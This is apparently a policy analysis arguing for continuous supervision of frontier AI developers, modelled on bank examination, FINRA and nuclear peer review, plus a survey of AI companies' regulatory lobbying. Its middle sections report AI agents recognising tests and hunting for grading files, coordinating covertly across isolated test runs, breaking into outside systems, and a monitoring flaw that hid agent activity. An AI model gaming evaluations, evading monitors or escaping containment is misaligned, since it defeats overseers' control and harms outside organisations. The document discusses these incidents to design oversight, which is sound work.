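Continuous supervision suits frontier AI better than product approval, mainly because models change quickly and can do harm before anyone outside the company uses them. The NRC, the FAA and the FDA are best known for approving products. Other regulators supervise a firm for as long as it is in business, without approving most of its products. Bank examiners, for example, do not approve each loan, but they can review any loan and object to how the bank lends.

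### Bank examiners

Each of the largest American banks has a dedicated team of federal supervisors who monitor it all year. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) explains that outsiders can't do this job from published accounts, which show how much a bank has lent but not how carefully it checked whether borrowers could repay. Examiners can read the loan files, question staff and test the bank's risk models. An examination can take up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group in London.

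Most of what examiners tell a bank is not legally binding, but banks usually comply because the agencies can penalize them in several ways. The agencies rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as capital and management, and a bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors. They can also refuse a merger, order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. Congress added many of these powers in 1966 and 1978. Under the 1863 banking law, the federal supervisor's main remedy was to close the bank, which was often too drastic to use.

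Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarizes research on the results of bank supervision. Supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail, and acting early reduces the cost to the deposit insurance fund but also makes credit harder to get.

Two failures in March 2023 show the limits of supervision. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved supervisory findings against the bank but had not forced it to fix them in time. In Switzerland, the financial regulator had made 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse in five years and listed 382 problems, but it had no power to fine the bank. Tarullo expects supervision to keep failing occasionally, even under officials who want it to be strict. Senior officials can't easily tell whether an examiner is doing a good job, and when they standardize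 the work to control it, they discourage the judgment that makes examiners useful.

### The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It took its present form in 2007. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and their fees provide much of FINRA's income. FINRA writes rules, which usually need the SEC's approval, and examines more than 3,000 firms.

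FINRA can demand documents and testimony from any member firm or its staff. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel a firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

An AI version of FINRA could pay well and change its methods quickly, like the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose. But industry money and experts may also make it lenient. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had warned its predecessor about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud years before the government stopped it.

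FINRA's model also has a legal weakness. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not make the final decision in enforcing federal law. A similar body for AI would therefore need a government agency to review such decisions before they took effect, and that agency would have to act quickly in an emergency.

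Congress could use this structure to enforce almost any set of duties. Victor Frimpong's comparison of five supervisory regimes, including American and Indian securities regulation, similarly separates how legal obligations are designed from who monitors and enforces them, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Peer review at nuclear plants

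American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at each site. The team watches people work, interviews them, and then grades the plant.

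INPO can't fine a plant or shut it down, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The reports are confidential, which makes staff more candid but prevents the public from checking whether a plant is improving.

The best-known case is the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant for years without much effect. In 1987, the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was at fault, and the company's president and chairman soon left. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that peer pressure worked partly because the NRC's authority backed it.

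Nuclear operators also have unusual reasons to help each other. Few of them compete for the same customers, and a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers face a similar risk of shared public backlash, but they do compete for the same customers, so OpenAI would be very unlikely to let Google's engineers spend two weeks watching how it trains models.

### How frontier AI compares with older industries

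Six questions help to show which of these methods would work for AI.

| | Reactors | Airliners | Medicines | Banks | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can regulators measure the hazard? | Fairly well | Fairly well | Fairly well, in trials | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
| Does the product stay fixed after approval? | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| How often do new versions appear? | Decades apart | Years apart | Years apart | Business changes daily | Months apart |
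| How many firms are there? | About two dozen US operators | Two dominant makers | Hundreds | More than 4,000 in the US | A handful of leading US developers |
| Can it do harm before release? | Little, before fuel is loaded | Mainly to test crews | Mainly to trial volunteers | There is no single release | Yes, to outsiders |
| Can a regulator recall it? | It can shut the plant | It can ground the fleet | Mostly | It can close the bank | Only if the developer hosts it |

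Measuring risk in AI is most like measuring it in banking. Tarullo points out that nobody can observe a bank's chance of failing the way an inspector can measure the pollution leaving a factory. Regulators therefore use substitutes, such as the capital a bank holds against losses, and banks adapt to them. When an international rule required no capital for credit lines of up to a year, banks began to offer many lines that lasted just under a year.

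Tests of dangerous abilities are also substitutes, and a model, unlike a drug in a trial, can behave better because it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that signs that a model recognized a test rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for the file containing the grading program. When researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, the models did more covert harm. A good test result may therefore mean only that the model noticed the test.

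A frontier model can also change after officials test it. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, contrast AI with the scorecards banks used to judge borrowers, which were short lists of factors that stayed the same for some time and that a supervisor could trace to documents. The developer of a frontier model can add web search, increase the amount of text it can handle or let customers train it further. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests retesting after significant changes like these, and also when outsiders find new ways to get more out of a model, which can happen without any action by the developer.

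Close supervision is easier because few firms develop frontier AI. A government that can afford examiners for the largest banks can afford a team for each leading AI developer. But each team would have few other companies to compare its developer with, and examiners who wanted to leave government would have few places to work besides that developer. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised, and AI examiners would need a similar rule.

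The clearest reason not to rely on product approval is that AI models can cause harm before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in mid-2026 did so during internal training and tests. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that the agents had been exchanging messages between test runs that were meant to be separate. OpenAI wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days. Engineers had noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. A regulator that examined only finished models would have been too late to prevent any of these incidents.

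Recall is possible only for hosted models. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours, but nobody could recall the downloaded copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### A ten-month review and a five-month cycle

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, on November 9. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug within ten months after an initial check. A review of that length would take twice as long as the time between the two Claude releases.

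The table assumes that each model was ready for review on the day Anthropic actually released it.

| | Ten-month review | 30-day review | Standing approval of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 goes on sale | April 9, 2027 | July 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 |
| Fable 5.2 goes on sale | September 9, 2027 | December 9, 2026 | November 9, 2026 |

If each review took ten months, Anthropic would still release a model every five months, provided officials could review several at once. But when Fable 5 went on sale, Fable 5.2 would already have spent five months in review and, at the same pace, its successor would just be ready. Anthropic could use both newer models internally unless the law prevented it. The public and most outside researchers would be studying a model two versions older than the one most likely to cause an accident inside the company.

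The regulator would also need many more people. If each developer released a model every five months and each review took ten months, each developer would have two models under review at any time, so five developers would mean ten reviews at once. If each review needed a dozen people, as a large bank examination does, the regulator would need 120 reviewers, four times CAISI's whole staff by Rasser's count. If it could handle only five reviews at once, it would fall behind by six models a year.

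A 30-day review would take about a fifth of the time between the two Fable models, and the regulator would usually have only one review under way. The review might not delay the developer much if, as Rasser expects, it overlapped with the company's own tests. But officials might learn too little. In March 2026, an evaluator from the research group METR spent three weeks testing only part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Thirty days might be enough for reviewers who already know the company, but hardly for a team new to it.

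With standing approval, the regulator would approve the developer's security, testing and monitoring, and keep checking them. The developer could then release most models without waiting. A large jump in a dangerous ability, or a failed test, would trigger a 30-day review. If one release in three triggered a review, the average delay across all releases would be ten days. Officials could also suspend the approval if the company's internal controls failed, even if it wasn't about to release anything. A well-run company may still build a model with an ability nobody expected, so the triggers would have to depend on tests that someone outside the company had checked.

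Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. If checking time kept growing relative to building time, the regulator would know that its timetable no longer worked. But a company could report a shorter checking time by checking less, so someone would also have to judge the quality of the checks.

### Safety cases and pre-approval

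A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer makes the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The method suits technologies that change too quickly for detailed rules, because a company can use a new safeguard as long as it can explain why the safeguard works.

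For a frontier model, the main claim might be that agents can't break into outside systems during internal testing. The developer could support it with three smaller claims: the network blocks outside connections, a monitor detects any attempt to get around the block, and staff stop the test quickly when the monitor raises an alarm. Outsiders could then try to break out and time the response. At OpenAI, the first of these smaller claims would have failed, and so would the third, because engineers took two months to understand the traffic they had seen.

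Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) described several kinds of argument a developer might make for a model's safety, including that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not try to cause one. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve, and the third depends heavily on tests that a model may detect as tests. Developers will probably have to rely more and more on safeguards, which outsiders can judge properly only from inside the company.

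Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the contractor had left open 40% of the hazards in its safety case, and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and publish the results.

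Several papers propose combining safety cases with government permission. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and supervising developers closely while regulators learn enough to write detailed rules. It suggests requiring a safety case before release and perhaps basing regulators permanently in developers' offices. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the regulator approve a plan for safe and secure training before it starts. It acknowledges that a regulator may be unable to say what makes a model ready for release, and that a developer may be unable to prove it has met the conditions, but considers neither problem insurmountable. Both problems have since become worse because some models can recognize when they are being tested.

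*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gradual approach. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a safety case before each run, and eventually need approval, as rocket launches already do. Regulating training deals with harm inside the company better than approval at release does. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists, so the safety case has to show that the company could contain a model more capable than it expects.

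### Reviewers inside AI companies

In October 2026, Baird urged Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies, without waiting for the commission on AI to finish its work. Baird left the design open, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) had set out a detailed one the month before. Reviewers would have the same access as employees who do similar work, remain at the company continuously, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would take serious problems to the company's board and, if other safeguards failed, to the government.

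METR's three weeks at Anthropic are good evidence that access matters. Its evaluator found that changing one software setting caused Anthropic to mislabel the activity of internal agents, which made Anthropic's monitors much less likely to check that activity. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems.

The first larger program is more limited than the proposals. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would send assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

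Those limits are considerable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would deter the employees with the most to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programs exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

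More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets stricter conditions. It says that developers should not own the organizations that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators should control the content of their reports.

Even under those conditions, the reviewers would need the company's permission to be there, whereas bank and nuclear inspectors enter by law and a company can't make them leave. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. That option might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would defeat the purpose of a legal requirement. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything,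 and they propose a supervisor who can. They add that bank supervision began by agreement among the banks before statutes made it binding, so OpenAI's program could still be a useful start.

### What to borrow, adapt and leave out

Most methods of bank supervision would also work for AI. A regulator could keep a small team at each leading developer, with a legal right to see records, question staff and watch tests of unreleased models. It would also need penalties stronger than a warning but weaker than a shutdown, such as requiring the company to fix its monitoring before it starts another training run. The collapses of Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank suggest that the regulator should also have enough power to enforce the team's findings, and a deadline after which officials must either use that power or explain publicly why they have not.

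Safety cases would need frequent updates, because an argument about Fable 5 might not hold for Fable 5.2 or even for Fable 5 with new tools. Peer review would need independent evaluators instead of rivals' engineers. INPO's practice of comparing grades in front of chief executives could still work well in an industry with so few chief executives. A body like FINRA could employ the evaluators if a government agency kept the power to overrule it.

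Ten-month reviews of every model do not suit frontier AI, and neither do the financial buffers that protect banks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that AI regulators can adapt the buffers and stress tests that governments introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Stress tests are easy to adapt, since officials could make a developer practice shutting down thousands of agents at short notice. But capital protects a bank because the bank's losses are financial. Large reserves could help an AI company compensate victims, but not recover a stolen model.

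Approval before release is still the best tool for powerful models with downloadable weights. An American regulator could require it of American companies, but could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model that Americans then download.

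## What large AI companies have asked for and what they have opposed

Large AI companies often say they want regulation, and they have often opposed the bills that would regulate them. These positions can be consistent, because executives who ask for regulation may want any of four things:

- **One national rule.** Congress would override state laws (preemption), so that a developer had a single set of duties.
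- **Light rules.** The law would ask little of developers, usually that they publish some information about their models.
- **Binding safety rules.** Developers would have to test and secure their models, with penalties if they failed to.
- **An independent body.** Somebody outside the company, such as a regulator or an auditor, would judge whether it had met the rules.

A federal law that overrode every state law and required nothing of developers would satisfy a company that wanted only a single, light national standard, but it would leave the public with less protection than it has now.

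### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI work above a certain level of capability. He also asked for independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He wanted small companies and open-source projects below that level exempted. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

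Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which also proposed a new agency to license the most capable models and the data centers that ran them. Google argued against a "Department of AI" in a June 2023 filing with the Commerce Department, saying that existing regulators should oversee AI with advice from NIST.

OpenAI was less keen on strict rules in Europe. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

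On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. When its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous." He asked instead for one federal framework with a "light touch." Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had promoted licensing in 2023, testified at the same hearing, mostly about electricity, workers' skills and exports.

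Although Cruz's question was loaded, Altman had changed his position on the main point, from binding rules applied by an agency to light rules that were the same in every state. The 2023 proposal covered only the most capable systems, but OpenAI's own models would have needed a license, which is a form of prior approval.

### The fight over California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. An early version would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers.

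Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Meta objected mainly that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with openly released models. In a letter of August 21, 2024, OpenAI said that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should handle national security risks.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July it offered to support the bill only if lawmakers amended it, mainly to punish companies for catastrophes they caused rather than police their precautions beforehand. Lawmakers made many of the changes in August. They removed from the bill the Frontier Model Division and the attorney general's power to seek penalties for careless safety practices before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company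 xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill more plainly. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, even if nobody used them for anything risky.

Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047, the strongest American AI bill of its time, and then gave it lukewarm support. Amodei still counts work on a substitute for the bill as part of his record on AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

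SB 53, the disclosure law that followed, divided the companies less. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called SB 53 a positive step only after it became law. In July, Meta had refused to sign the EU code, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed.

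Quartz reported that in an essay in early 2026, Amodei named SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early templates and warned that clumsy overreach would provoke a backlash. By June he also wanted outside testing and for the government to have the power to block releases.

### The preemption campaigns of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government should set the rules. In February 2025, the White House asked the public for ideas on AI policy. OpenAI replied in March by suggesting a voluntary partnership in which developers would work with the government and get relief from state laws on frontier models. Google also asked that month for federal law to override state rules on frontier AI. At this point, OpenAI was asking for a single national standard but not for binding safety rules.

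In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep it. Amodei called the ban far too blunt in *The New York Times* on June 5 and asked for a federal disclosure standard instead. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to attach it to the yearly defense bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House recommended preemption to Congress and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

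The Great American AI Act draft of June 4, 2026, which would override state laws for three years, was a harder case for Anthropic because it did contain federal safety rules. On June 10, the company said Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthropic still accepted preemption on that condition, which it had trouble with later in the year.

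### Lobbying and election money

The older companies spend far more on lobbying. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, Google's parent company about $15 million and Microsoft about $10 million, according to their disclosures. OpenAI spent $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. These totals cover all the companies' federal lobbying, including on antitrust and children's privacy, so they don't show how much went to AI rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each increased their spending to about $3 million in 2025.

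Election spending is easier to interpret, because several groups exist mainly to influence AI policy. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The group wants a single national framework, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups to support friendly candidates for state office. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million.

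On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI's president were funding opposing campaigns on state regulation, so the industry does not have a single position on it.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Amodei went further in an essay published on September 12 (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since the summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

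Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between competitors would be legally difficult and would need government support.

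Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favorably to the plan. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the leading company suggested it. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called the plan a cartel. They pointed to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a self-regulatory standards body, and thought existing laws were enough.

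The cartel accusation is a reasonable warning about the second step, because competitors who agree to slow down may also be agreeing to spend less. It applies poorly to the first step, because a company can bring in outside evaluators without any agreement with a rival.

### OpenAI's statements from September to November

OpenAI responded mostly by proposing standards. On September 21, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and a common way of reporting incidents. The same statement described building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's main goals, so OpenAI was asking for rules on self-improving AI while working toward it.

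A later policy paper, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, is closer to a request for binding rules. It says governments should require developers, the services that run models, and the businesses and people who use them to secure the systems they control. It also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and for "harmonized" rules on disclosure, which could mean similar laws in every state or a single federal law that replaces state laws. Public testing before release is compatible with Altman's position in 2025, as long as the testers can't refuse permission to release a model.

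On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the company isolates models during research, tests and monitors them when staff use them, and blocks misuse after release. These practices are voluntary, and OpenAI could change them without anyone's permission. On November 30, Altman and Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and offers a starting point for shared safety standards. Altman, who in 2023 had wanted a license for systems above a threshold, was now suggesting that some systems might be too capable to build at all.

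### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile turned its June framework into a draft bill and shown it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16. Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own and said it contained the proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

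The bill would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while leaving states free to pass laws on matters such as child safety. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's text would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

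The federal powers that would replace these state laws were narrow. The Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Commerce would need a federal court order, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, noted that the text did not require the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

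Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim acknowledged that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him at length. Cimino said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the company would revise the draft to protect the states' role in areas such as standards for evaluators. One reason to include preemption at all, he said, was that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety bill without it. He wanted courts to guard against abuse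 of the power to block models, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never used it. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the promised revision on October 20.

Mowshowitz was unpersuaded. He thinks officials should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

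Some critics said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. That seems true of the states, which would have lost powers. It is less clear for the federal government, because Cimino said the bill would leave export controls and other national-security powers in place. If so, the draft would not have protected Anthropic from another letter like the one in June.

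Anthropic's June framework had presented several options, including one in which an agency acted on its own. When the company had to write a single version, it chose a court order, the option that protected developers most.

### Amodei's essay of November 30

In his next essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists them as follows:

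1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must undergo testing and auditing.
3. They must have embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people.
5. The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

The newest idea is a "speed limit" that would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic began with 14 days for its own models and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) adds that the company's waiting period could get longer over time. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than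 a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to require, which suggests he doesn't think a company can wait that long unless its rivals have to as well.

The essay also took a firmer position on state laws than the draft bill had. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei added that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

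The five principles do not include a new regulator. Amodei wants evaluators to be independent of the developer, but he does not require the officials who act on their findings to be independent of the president.

Amodei's essay had a mixed reception at best. Mowshowitz agreed with it on state laws and lawsuits but considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate. *National Review*, introducing Terry's report *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), described a chilly reception outside the company. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules. The essay may be better received in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), expects the White House may still resist.

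On December 7, Amodei said that congressional offices had asked for the text of the October draft. He said he had not read it himself and that his team had gone too far by producing a complete document with overly broad language on preemption. According to EconoTimes, he also said that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would lobby in person at the state and federal levels in the coming months.

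This explains how the draft came about, but it only partly explains what Anthropic wants. In October, Cimino said that common federal standards made sense for disclosing tests and reporting incidents, which are the main subjects of SB 53. If Amodei's "most areas" excludes those two, a revised bill could still displace much of the California law that Anthropic endorsed. The revised text will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than either man's statements.

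### Which company has asked for what

The table gives each company's clearest public positions, with dates because several have changed.

| Company | One national rule | Light rules | Binding safety rules | An independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since March 2025 | Yes, in May 2025 | Yes in 2023, and on security in 2026 | Licensing agency in 2023; public testing in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Only with a strong federal law; mainly a floor since November 2026 | Disclosure rules in 2025, then much more | Yes: SB 53 in 2025, a federal law in 2026 | Outside evaluators, with a government agency to enforce |
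| Google | Yes, in March 2025 | Preferred existing regulators in 2023 | No detailed request | Opposed a new AI department in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Reportedly lobbied for the state ban in 2025 | No clear request | Yes, in 2023 | Licensing agency in 2023 |
| Meta | Reportedly lobbied for the state ban in 2025 | Yes, through its election spending | Refused the EU code in 2025 | No clear request |

The closest Google and Meta have come to requesting binding rules was in September 2026, when they signed the White House accord, including its statement that it might make sense to turn the companies' promises into law. Microsoft did not sign the accord, and its clearest statement on licensing is more than three years old.

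### Investors, small companies and open-weight developers

Many investors and smaller developers oppose pre-approval altogether. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047. They argued that a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up can't.

Legislators usually respond to concerns about small companies by exempting them. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, or to developers who spent at least $10 million modifying one. Opponents replied that thresholds set today might cover ordinary start-ups in a few years as companies spend more on training. According to EconoTimes, David Sacks made a similar objection in 2026, warning that proposed safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more than large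 companies.

Exemptions help less when developers publish their models' weights. Such a developer can test a model before release but can't monitor users, install a better filter in copies that others run, or switch those copies off. A rule that requires any of those last three things may amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, had this problem with SB 1047, so the disagreement over open weights is not simply between large and small companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could meet such a rule much more easily because they sell access to models they host.

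## How clear rules can benefit a large AI developer

A rule can cost a large developer money and still leave it better off. It may make an expensive model a safer investment, replace several sets of duties with one, make rivals pay for the same precautions, or give customers, insurers and courts more reason to trust the company. None of these benefits requires competitors to leave the market, though some large companies may also hope that rules will push rivals out.

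### The value of an early answer

Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on a new model. The model will earn $24 billion if the government allows it and nothing if the government blocks it. The two outcomes are equally likely. The table gives the average profit in four situations. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer builds at once, without knowing the decision | 0.5 × 24 − 10 | $2 billion |
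| It learns the decision before spending anything | 0.5 × (24 − 10) | $7 billion |
| It waits a year for the decision, at 10% interest | 7 ÷ 1.1 | About $6.4 billion |
| It is certain of permission, which costs $1 billion to obtain | 24 − 10 − 1 | $13 billion |

Learning the government's decision first is worth an extra $5 billion to the developer, even though the government blocks just as many models. The developer gains only because it finds out, before spending the money, that a model will be blocked.

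The developer should wait, because the option to decide later is worth $6.4 billion, while it can expect to make only $2 billion by building now. The ordinary test for an investment would favor building at once because the expected profit is positive. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, explains that this test fails when a company can't get its money back and could decide later, because investing now gives up the option to wait. With these figures, the developer should build at once only if the chance of permission is above about 89%, compared with 42% under the ordinary test.

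Competition makes waiting less attractive. If waiting a year would let rivals take so many customers that the model earned less than $14.4 billion, the developer should build at once despite the risk. Uncertainty would then make the model a worse investment without delaying it. This probably describes frontier AI better, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after the June export order, although Congress had settled nothing. A developer can also recover part of its investment when the government blocks a model, because the same computers can train another one. If it could recover half of its $10 billion, building at once would be worth $4.5 billion.

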